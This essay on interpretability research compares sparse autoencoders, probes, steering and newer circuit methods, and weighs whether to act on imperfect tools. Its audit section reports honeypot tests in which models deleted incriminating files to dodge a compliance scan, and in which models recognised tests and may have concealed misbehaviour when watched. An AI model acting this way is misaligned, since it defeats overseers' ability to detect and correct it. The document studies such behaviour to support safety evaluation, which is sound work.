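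Strengthening this latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The researchers used randomly chosen latents at the same strength as a control. The strength was about twice the usual length of the activation, which put the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself. Refusals also fell sharply when the researchers changed the weights so that no layer could write to the latent's direction, which is better evidence that the model normally uses it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

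The latent also seems to act by reducing the attention of some heads that retrieve facts from the position of a name. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" latent reduced their attention even to known names.

This is a good finding, but it doesn't show what SAEs can do without labels. Training the SAE required no labels, but Ferrando and colleagues chose the latents using examples they had already sorted into known and unknown. They could have computed a difference-in-means direction from the same examples. Their main steering experiment compared the latents with random ones, not with such a direction, so it doesn't show that they needed an SAE.

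The dictionary did make a direction easier to interpret. In a second experiment, the researchers found a latent that distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that the cause of a fire was still under investigation or that someone's condition had not been disclosed, which suggests that it represents missing information in general. Researchers could run a dense probe on ordinary text in the same way, but its single direction might mix several concepts.

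### Is the contest fair?

Most of these comparisons begin with a concept that a person has named and labelled, which suits supervised methods. A probe on SAE latents also starts with a mathematical disadvantage, as a commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out. Its score is a weighted sum of latent strengths, *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ. Each strength comes from the activation **x** by the encoder's formula, *z* = ReLU(**m** · **x** + *b*). When all the chosen latents are active, the ReLU changes nothing, and the score is

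(*w*₁**m**₁ + … + *w*ₖ**m**ₖ) · **x** + a constant

This is a weighted sum of the numbers in **x**, which a dense probe can learn directly, so an SAE probe has little advantage when there is enough clean data. It can do better on misleading data if its limited choice of latents keeps it from learning accidental patterns.

Marks thinks the DeepMind experiment really tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few concepts, and doubts that even a perfect dictionary would provide that advantage. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a wide gap implied the dictionary had failed to find the right concept.

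Another possible explanation for the gap, which the DeepMind researchers also raise, is that the model has no single feature for harmful intent. A dense probe could then combine many features to match the human category, while a faithful dictionary would have no single latent for that category. The gap would still be a reason to use a dense probe to flag harmful intent, but it would not be evidence that the dictionary misdescribed the model.

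An example from Kantamneni and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide between these explanations. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The model may have a feature for living rooms in any language that the SAE missed. Or it may have a separate feature for the English phrase, in which case the latent was accurate and only the label was too broad.

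Marks considers it fairer to let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier should rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, but had a language model, rather than a person, read descriptions of eight latents and rank their relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks. The AUC dropped by much more than that between familiar and unfamiliar data, so misleading latents were not the main problem.

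### How probes and steering go wrong

Simple methods can produce false findings too. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. In their dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Anyone who saw only the probe's accuracy might have concluded that the model represents whether a text was written by a machine.

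A probe that detects the right concept may still give a poor direction for steering. Suppose the first number in an activation is *s* + *n*, where *s* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and *n* is unrelated variation. The second number is just *n*. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves *s*, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction also changes the second number, which the model may use for something else. The difference in means is (1, 0), because *n* has the same average whether or not the concept is present. This may help explain why linear probes and difference in means did equally well at detection in AxBench but not at steering.

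An intervention can also succeed by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied experiments that take an activation from prompt B and replace its component along a direction **v** with the one from prompt A:

**x**(patched) = **x**(B) + (**v** · **x**(A) − **v** · **x**(B))**v**

Suppose one part of a model outputs (2, 0) on prompt A and (0, 0) on prompt B. No later layer uses the first number. The second could change the model's answer, but it is zero on both prompts. If a researcher patches the component along the unit vector **v** = (1, 1)/√2 from prompt A into prompt B, the output on B becomes (1, 1). The second number is now above zero, so the model may answer as if it had been given prompt A. The researcher would then conclude that this part of the model carries the difference between the prompts, although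 the model never uses it for that purpose.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence received something. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem than the inside of an MLP, where many directions have no effect on later layers.

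In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but agree that Makelov and colleagues' work advanced the field.

Researchers can check for this effect by also patching the whole activation. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching everything doesn't, the one-direction patch has probably activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In the two-number example, replacing the whole activation with (2, 0) leaves the second number at zero, so the answer stays the same. Patching along the difference in means between the two prompts, which is also (2, 0), doesn't change the answer either. The risk is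 therefore greatest for directions that researchers find by searching for a large effect on the output.

### Matching the method to the question

When researchers can name a concept and collect good examples of it, supervised methods should be the default. A dense probe is usually best for detecting the concept, provided that the test data differ enough from the training data to show whether the probe has learned accidental patterns. For a claim about what causes a behaviour, it is better to start with difference in means and then ablate the resulting direction. Someone who only wants to change what a model writes should usually just prompt it.

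The critic is therefore right that these findings don't support sparse dictionaries. But the findings look firm partly because of the questions researchers use supervised methods to answer. The researchers choose the concept in advance, so they have less to interpret afterwards and can easily repeat the test on another model.

Dictionaries are more useful when researchers can recognise a behaviour but don't know what drives it. They can use a latent to form a hypothesis, then test it with a difference-in-means direction. Dictionaries are also more useful when researchers know the concept but have no data that isolate it, though they then have to rely on the latents' labels, which were a major weakness of SAEs in AxBench.

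## Do findings survive when the tools improve?

There is little point in waiting for better tools unless they are coming and would change the conclusions. Several alternatives to sparse dictionaries now exist, at least in early form, and researchers have used some of them to recheck older findings.

### Models trained with sparse weights

When researchers fit a sparse dictionary to a finished model, the resulting circuits may reflect the dictionary as well as the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training models that are easier to read from the start. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places in the residual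 stream, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task when they fixed everything else in the model at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the string.

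Another circuit suggested that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. To decide whether a list is nested, and so needs two closing brackets, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. For example, if the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is high enough, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is too low. When Gao and colleagues tested long lists, the complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

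In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these circuits with a well-known 2022 circuit that lets a model identify the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who received something. The 2022 circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons.

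The new circuits also passed a slightly stricter test. The 2022 researchers replaced the parts outside their circuit with averages over prompts for the same task. Those averages retain whatever the prompts have in common, which can include information the circuit would otherwise have to compute. Gao's team used averages over the model's whole training text, which contain less of that information.

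Gao acknowledges that the comparison is awkward, because his team built new models instead of explaining existing ones. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, and his team considers such models unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that having to train new models is a downside, but one they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. Removing weights from an existing model may not produce simpler circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruned vision transformers had slightly larger circuits than the dense originals.

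To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the type of quotation mark in a sparse model's activations and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second trial had a weaker effect. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach again relies on a dictionary, with its reconstruction error.

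### Small circuits that the model does not use

The search for the smallest circuit can also produce artifacts. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a replication on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, though less clearly on one of the three tasks. The author also tested a nonsense task in which "when leo went to the woods," had to continue with "is", and the same sentence about a girl had to continue with "when". The model had no reason to have learned this task, but the search still found a circuit that performed it with over 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

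In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences whose names had the same gender, so it must have relied on the first name, but many of the circuits relied on the second.

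A commenter who works on another of the new methods had seen similar problems and suggested that a search can remove important parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose three parts add 1, 4 and −4 to the score for an answer, for a total of 1. Removing the last two leaves the score at 1, so the first part seems to explain everything. But removing only the second part lowers the score to −3. The commenter recommends letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to remove, so that a circuit can't pass the test because of cancellation.

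### Decomposing weights instead of activations

The commenter's own method, parameter decomposition, splits a trained model's weights into a sum of simpler components:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

Only a few components should matter on any given input. To enforce this during training, researchers ablate subsets of the other components, chosen at random or by an adversary, and the output should stay the same.

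The method is meant to avoid a weakness of dictionaries trained on activations, which can pick up structure from the text even when a model has learned nothing. It also works on existing models but is at an early stage. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could individually explain many of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not those in dense models. According to the paper, the field has yet to find a readable breakdown of a dense model's weights.

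### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers may have given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, which already mixes the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method to estimate each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to make verbs agree with their subjects almost as well as the whole model did, and SAE circuits were no smaller than the neuron circuits.

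Neurons are part of the model, so this method has no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on a dictionary's size or random seed. Other faults remain. Like the builders of attribution graphs, Arora and colleagues freeze attention patterns when estimating influence, so their circuits also can't explain why a model attends where it does. A comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The commenter who described the cancellation problem suspects that it affects neuron circuits too, but has not checked.

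### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech.

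An older method, the logit lens, reads a middle layer's activation as if it were the final one. This fails if later layers move the information. Suppose a middle layer represents "Texas" as (1, 0), but the model's output depends only on the second number. The logit lens finds nothing, even if later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix that records how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

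*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂**h**(final) / ∂**h**(ℓ)

In the example, this matrix would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). The full formula then applies the model's usual last steps, where *W* is the matrix that gives each word its score:

lens(**h**) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*(ℓ)**h**))

Each of the lens's directions comes with a word attached, so the lens avoids the unreliable labels that were a major weakness of SAEs. However, the basic version covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The lens also misses most of what the model represents. According to the paper, it captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely.

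### Findings that researchers have rechecked

Arora and colleagues looked for several of Anthropic's CLT findings among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful labels. These fell into six groups that matched those in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

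The two-step route is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of CLTs. But the result comes from a different model, so it can't confirm the details of Claude's diagram. The researchers also knew which groups to look for and chose a steering strength for each. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer at any strength they reported. Some neurons also fit their groups poorly, such as one in the "say Austin" group whose label is about words ending in "un".

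The results for addition were also mostly favourable. Anthropic had found latents in Claude for the last digit of a sum. Arora and colleagues tested Llama on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they found at least one neuron whose influence on the answer clearly distinguished sums ending in that digit from the rest. As a check, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by other numbers, such as 3 or 7. They found almost none, except for 2 and 5, which both divide 10. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

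Part of the finding about antonyms did not reappear in Llama. Using 54 prompts in nine languages, the researchers found neurons for the language, for concepts such as "hot" and for scales such as temperature, but no single neuron for the idea of an antonym. The CLT for Claude did have antonym latents, and intervening on them changed the answer. Llama may spread the idea over many neurons or work differently from Claude. The operation may also depend on attention, which neither method traces.

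Comparing tools on the same model avoids some of this doubt. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out which neurons help GPT-2 Small complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The interpretability company Goodfire trained its own CLT on that model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports finding latents for larger numbers without the earlier study's laborious experiments.

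The details were less tidy than in the neuron account. One of the most influential latents promoted 62 even when the war began in '90, while another contributed only when it began in '11. A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what this task requires. Goodfire also found a latent that promoted even numbers after odd ones and was active in phrases such as "pros and cons". It may represent opposites in general, which the 2023 study had not reported.

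Some of these differences may come from the analysis. Goodfire chose its latents using a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many. It also calculated each latent's effect in isolation, so the results could miss interactions between latents. The narrow latents look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison, and CLTs are known to favour lookup tables in a toy network. The replication therefore supports the broad account but gives little reason to prefer the CLT's way of dividing it into latents.

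Anthropic's researchers also used the Jacobian lens on a model trained to please biased reward models, like the one that recommended chocolate for soup, and found the words "reward" and "bias". In safety tests of other models, they sometimes found "fake" and "fictional", and ablating those representations could reveal harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. These results fit the earlier evidence from natural language autoencoders, but leave the same doubt about whether the model believes it is being tested.

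### Are these findings typical?

In all these cases, the broad claim held up better than the details. Llama also seems to identify the state as a step towards naming its capital, and GPT-2 does contain parts that promote later years. The tools differed in how they divided the work among units, and sometimes in whether a particular unit existed at all. The evidence on planned rhymes is similar. Researchers found a mechanism at the line break without using a dictionary, but only in some models.

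This record is evidence against the view that current tools produce mostly artifacts. If they did, even the best-known findings should often have disappeared when researchers changed tools. The record is weaker support for findings that nobody has rechecked, because researchers tend to recheck famous results, which became famous partly because they were clear. The steps are also easy to guess in a question like the capital of the state containing Dallas, where anyone would think of Texas. Someone who knows what to look for among hundreds of neurons has a good chance of finding something that fits.

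The hidden objective was harder to guess, but researchers had trained it into the model and knew what it was. A fairer test would be to recheck a random sample of published findings, including obscure ones, on the original models with a tool that has different faults. Until someone does that, a claim that a model's computation includes one particular step deserves more trust than a detailed diagram of that computation, and a finding that has held up when checked with a second tool deserves more trust than one that hasn't.

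### How would anyone know that a tool is better?

Researchers judge the new tools by different standards. Gao's team and Arora's both look for small circuits that preserve a behaviour, and check that the behaviour suffers without them. The Jacobian lens produces lists of words, so researchers can't judge it that way. Even among circuits, the smallest may not be the most faithful. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* set unused parts to zero rather than to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but its author later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones.

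Stricter tests exist, but Gao concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strongest ones. Even circuits 16 times smaller still score zero, so someone waiting for better tools can't yet use those tests to rank them.

Gao also expects researchers to find flaws in the metrics as they make progress on them, and to need new ones. A commenter on his post points to another difficulty, self-repair. When researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts can compensate, so the ablated part can look unimportant even when the model normally uses it.

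Waiting for better tools can therefore have a defined end only if we are waiting for a specific limitation to be fixed. For example, someone could withhold judgment on how Claude's antonym latents change the answer until a tool can trace attention. Gao and colleagues credit Kamath and colleagues with progress in 2025 on explaining attention patterns, but note that the results are usually still too tangled to give simple circuits.

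## What waiting costs when decisions have dates

Researchers lose little by withholding judgment on how Claude's antonym latents work until a tool can trace attention, because nobody needs the answer by a certain date. But developers make decisions about releasing and monitoring models on a schedule that doesn't depend on progress in interpretability. If they ignore what current tools show, they have to decide with less evidence. How much they lose by waiting depends on how much difference that evidence would have made.

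### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 "synthetic honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and learns from emails that a compliance scan could expose its own misconduct. It also learns of a maintenance window in which it could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any of the honeypots, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action, such as deleting the evidence, in about 11% of them.

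However, over 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers mentioned that the scenario looked like a test. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* points out that discarding these answers might not solve the problem, since the model could recognise a test without saying so. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to this awareness.

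Anthropic's researchers therefore examined the model's activations. They trained an SAE on a snapshot from late in the model's training and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. The latent whose activity grew most on the honeypots was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". They measured its activity on the prompts alone, so it could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

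They then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten came from SAE latents. The other four came from differences between the activations at the ends of paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Steering away from any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Steering away from some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the honeypots. Steering with ten randomly chosen latents, at the same strength as the original ten, produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehavior was not just a result of disturbing the model.

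Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Nanda's team explained its change of strategy, uses this audit as its motivating example. According to the post, measured misalignment had dropped to 0%, but subtracting one direction revealed a rate of about 8%.

That summary oversimplifies the results. The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. It is close to the highest result from 14 directions, most of which gave between 0% and 5%, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the output. Steering raised the rate from zero to one or a few cases in 50 in scenarios that tempt the model to sabotage research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

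The steering may also have changed more than the model's awareness of tests. Suppose one number in an activation represents that awareness and another represents a tendency to act ethically. If the researchers subtract the direction (1, 1) from the activation (3, 2), they get (2, 1), lowering both. The model may then behave worse even if its awareness of the test never affected its behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but thinks it unlikely, partly because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct.

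Evidence from the unsteered model is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot, the activity of four of the latents predicted misaligned answers slightly better than chance, even among answers that did not mention a test.

The audit gave good, though not conclusive, evidence that the model scored well partly because it recognised tests. If Anthropic had waited for better tools, it would have had only a score of 0% and a reason to distrust that score. The main conclusion did not depend on the SAE's latents being features of the model, because the prompt pairs did not need a dictionary.

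Anthropic did withhold a conclusion about its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The developer Simon Willison quotes the model's system card, where the company declines to report full results from a set of behavioural tests. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Withholding doubtful results was reasonable, but Anthropic still released the model.

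### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer makes ten yes-or-no decisions about its models each year. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and today's tool is right 70% of the time. A better tool, due in 24 months, will be right 95% of the time. Before then, the developer will make 20 decisions. On average, it would get 14 right with today's tool and 10 right by guessing, so guessing until the better tool arrives would mean four fewer correct decisions.

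Forgoing today's tool can pay off only if this makes the better one arrive sooner, for example because the people who would have used the old tool help to build the new one. Suppose it arrives *m* months early. During the 24 − *m* months before then, the developer's accuracy is 20 percentage points lower than it would have been with today's tool. During the remaining *m* months, it is 25 points higher. The gain equals the loss when

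0.25*m* = 0.20(24 − *m*)

so *m* is 4.8 / 0.45, or about 11 months. Forgoing today's tool therefore pays only if it shortens the wait by almost half. The number of decisions per year makes no difference, since it would multiply both sides.

The calculation assumes that the decisions are evenly spaced and equally important, that both kinds of mistake do the same harm, and that the better tool will work as promised. It also assumes that using today's tool does nothing to improve the next one, which favors waiting. But Google DeepMind reports learning far more about SAEs from trying them on practical tasks than from measuring their reconstruction error and sparsity.

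The least realistic assumption is that a developer without the tool would have to guess, when it could use behavioural tests. If those tests are right 65% of the time, today's tool adds only 5 points, and the equation becomes

0.25*m* = 0.05(24 − *m*)

Now *m* is only 4 months, so the case for using an imperfect tool is weaker when there are good alternatives. But in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evidence in doubt came from the behavioural tests.

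It is hard to gain even four months by withholding belief in a finished experiment, because doubting it doesn't free anyone to build a better tool. Reassigning researchers might, but Google DeepMind counts only five people in the team that led the audit.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

A tool that is usually right can still do harm. Suppose two of a developer's ten models are dangerous, and the developer monitors all ten closely because it can't tell which two. A new tool then flags one of the dangerous models and clears the other nine models. The tool is right about nine of the ten, but if the developer stops monitoring the models it cleared, a dangerous one goes unwatched. A developer that would have monitored none of the models is better off with the tool, because it catches one dangerous model. The danger of false assurance therefore depends on how careful developers would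 have been without the tool.

The audit also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, even when the researchers suppressed its awareness of tests. This reassuring result deserves less trust than the finding that awareness affects behaviour, because steering may have left some awareness intact, and the model could behave worse without any. The researchers also found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, but Anthropic cautions that this does not rule out strategic deception.

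Tools that describe activations in words, such as natural language autoencoders, add another risk because they sometimes produce false descriptions. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, warns that these tools could wrongly report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated, which might lead an auditor to dismiss a good test result.

Early conclusions can also become established practice. A widely discussed post has already reduced the audit's range of results to "roughly 8%". Anthropic recommended making white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, a standard part of testing before release, and it included the suppression experiment in a later system card. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. A steering experiment that failed to suppress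 the model's awareness of being tested would also show modest effects, so repeating the same method can't reveal that failure.

This is a good reason to test the method, but not to stop using it in the meantime. Tim Hua, who has worked on the same problem outside Anthropic, has trained models to act differently when someone is evaluating them. Researchers know how such a model should behave when it doesn't think it is being tested, so they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour.

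### Basic science and short horizons

Attention to deadlines could also crowd out the research that leads to better tools. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years. In a comment on the team's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that such planning steers people away from important scientific discoveries. He doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Ngo wants more research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence, and he thinks engineering approaches would need luck to reduce risk.

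Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI even if no single result solves the problem. In its post, the team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it. But the team expects there to be too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. It suggests exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a practical task that can test the result. Researchers can explore for longer if they see signs of progress.

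The history of the audit, the best-known example of pragmatic interpretability, partly supports Ngo. According to Google DeepMind, the Anthropic team behind it mostly follows its curiosity and uses objective tasks to check its results at the end, so the audit owed something to open-ended exploration. Bau (2025) also responded to the post in *In Defense of Curiosity*, comparing the field's current situation to a period of change in 17th-century Venetian glassmaking.

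Leo Gao's argument for ambitious research, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also concerns the longer term. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to look very different from current models. He compares using safety methods that nobody understands to changing settings in broken software until it works, which gives no warning of when it will fail again. Google DeepMind replies that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's, and that if they don't, almost all experimental safety research will lose value, not just interpretability.

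Gao and Ngo both give reasons to fund slower and more general research, but neither gives a reason to ignore existing findings. The decision was about Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the design of future systems didn't affect whether the audit was right. Gao's argument also counts against waiting for a slightly better sparse dictionary, which would be out of date too if future systems worked differently.

Potts considers another kind of waiting, in which people keep improving models and put off investing in theories of how those models work. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt a particular theory while it is new and untested. But he compares doing without theories altogether to structural engineers saying they don't need models of wind shear.

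### Will AI researchers build the better tool?

Waiting would be less of a problem if AI systems could soon build better tools quickly and cheaply. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described an experiment in which Claude tried to make a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, less deceptive by training it further. On average, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers under the same rules closed 20%.

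If similar progress in interpretability delivered the better tool in six months instead of 24, forgoing today's tool until then would affect only five decisions in the earlier example and result in one fewer correct answer. The risk of false assurance might then outweigh the benefit of using today's tool. But if automated research would produce the better tool that quickly anyway, forgoing today's tool would not make it arrive sooner.

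It is also doubtful that the result carries over to interpretability. In one run, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts to reduce deception, each of which could be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, because it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research in general. Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, also gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 access to a server that scored each idea.

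Interpretability has no comparably good score, since a dictionary with lower reconstruction error isn't reliably closer to the model's features. Findings that researchers have tested by experiment, such as the intermediate step through Texas, could help fill this gap by giving automated researchers known results to reproduce. One supporter of Gao's programme expects that AI may automate much of the work and that research done now could help prepare for it. On that view, producing findings with today's tools helps researchers develop better tools.

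### How long there is to wait

The value of waiting also depends on when the most important decisions will come. Google DeepMind is uncertain when AGI will arrive, but thinks it likely enough within two to five years to favor research that can produce useful results in that time. The supporter of Gao's programme thinks the programme could plausibly take more than a few years.

Suppose the better tool is ten years away, but the last decision that matters comes in three. Using today's tool for those 36 months adds 20 percentage points to the developer's accuracy throughout. Forgoing it adds nothing until the better tool arrives at month *a*, and 45 points after that. The two are equal when

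0.45(36 − *a*) = 0.20 × 36

so *a* is 20 months. Waiting would have to turn a ten-year project into one of less than two years, which is hardly plausible.

If AGI is 20 years away, the next few years' decisions probably matter less than later ones, and a developer could move more people to slow, general research. Google DeepMind's team would still want frequent practical tests, because it thinks they speed up research. But it prefers to wait on some questions, such as how to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. It considers this problem extremely important but thinks it is hard to study productively while nobody knows what such models will look like.

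Developers could also postpone the decisions. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one commenter argues that people dismiss a pause in AI development too readily as politically unrealistic, since large political changes have often seemed impossible until they happened. Suppose that in the original example, a pause means there are no decisions to make in the first 12 of the 24 months. The break-even point is then

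0.25*m* = 0.20(12 − *m*)

or about 5 months instead of 11. The benefit depends on research continuing during the pause. If it stopped too, the developer would resume its decisions with the same tools and just as long to wait for better ones.

A pause in training new models could also leave researchers with less to study. According to Google DeepMind, people had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they recognised a test, but before 2025 researchers had seen only minor signs of it. Researchers could not have measured that effect by auditing models that didn't yet show it.

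## When a tool is good enough for its purpose

Anyone who bases a decision on an imperfect tool has to judge whether it is accurate enough for that decision. Chemists, drug developers and psychologists have long dealt with this problem through validation, which means showing that a method meets the requirements of a particular use rather than that it is good in general.

### Validation for a stated use

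The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of measurement science, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means providing objective evidence that an instrument meets specified requirements. Validation also requires that those requirements be "adequate for an intended use". Suppose a manufacturer promises that a thermometer is accurate to within 2 °C, and tests confirm this. The thermometer has been verified, but it isn't accurate enough to tell whether a child has a mild fever. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might explain 85% of the variance when its designers aimed for 80%, but this doesn't show that 80% is enough to trace why a model refuses a request.

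A method may also need new evidence when people use it on something else. JCGM's example is a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water and may also validate for human serum. Serum contains many other substances that could interfere. Testing SAEs on synthetic data is like testing the procedure in water, and using them on a language model is more like using the procedure on serum.

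Drug regulators have worked out in detail which tests a method needs for each kind of claim. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) covers the methods that companies use to check medicines before selling them. The laboratory first writes a protocol that states the method's purpose and the criteria for passing. If the method only has to identify a substance, the laboratory normally tests its specificity, or whether it responds to that substance and not to others. If the method has to show that an impurity stays below a limit, the laboratory also needs to know the smallest amount the method can detect. A method that measures the amount of the impurity also needs tests of accuracy and precision.

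Drug developers also match the amount of testing to the consequences of a mistake. They often measure biomarkers, which are bodily signs of a disease or of a drug's effect. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Sifting for gold dust in a mine of coal*, J. W. Lee and colleagues first applied the phrase "fit for purpose" to biomarkers in a 2006 paper. Under this approach, a brief exploratory validation is enough for a company looking for large effects among candidate drugs, but a measurement that will support an application for approval needs a much more thorough one. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly accepts a biomarker for a stated "context of use". A company can't assume that a biomarker accepted for selecting trial patients will also count as proof that the drug works.

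Psychologists often have a harder measurement problem than chemists, because there is no standard sample of anxiety to compare a patient with. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this in 1955 with the idea of construct validity, which is whether a measurement accurately reflects the abstract quality it is meant to measure (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Psychologists look for evidence of it in how the scores relate to other things. For example, anxiety scores should rise before an exam, and they shouldn't depend mainly on how well people can read the questions.

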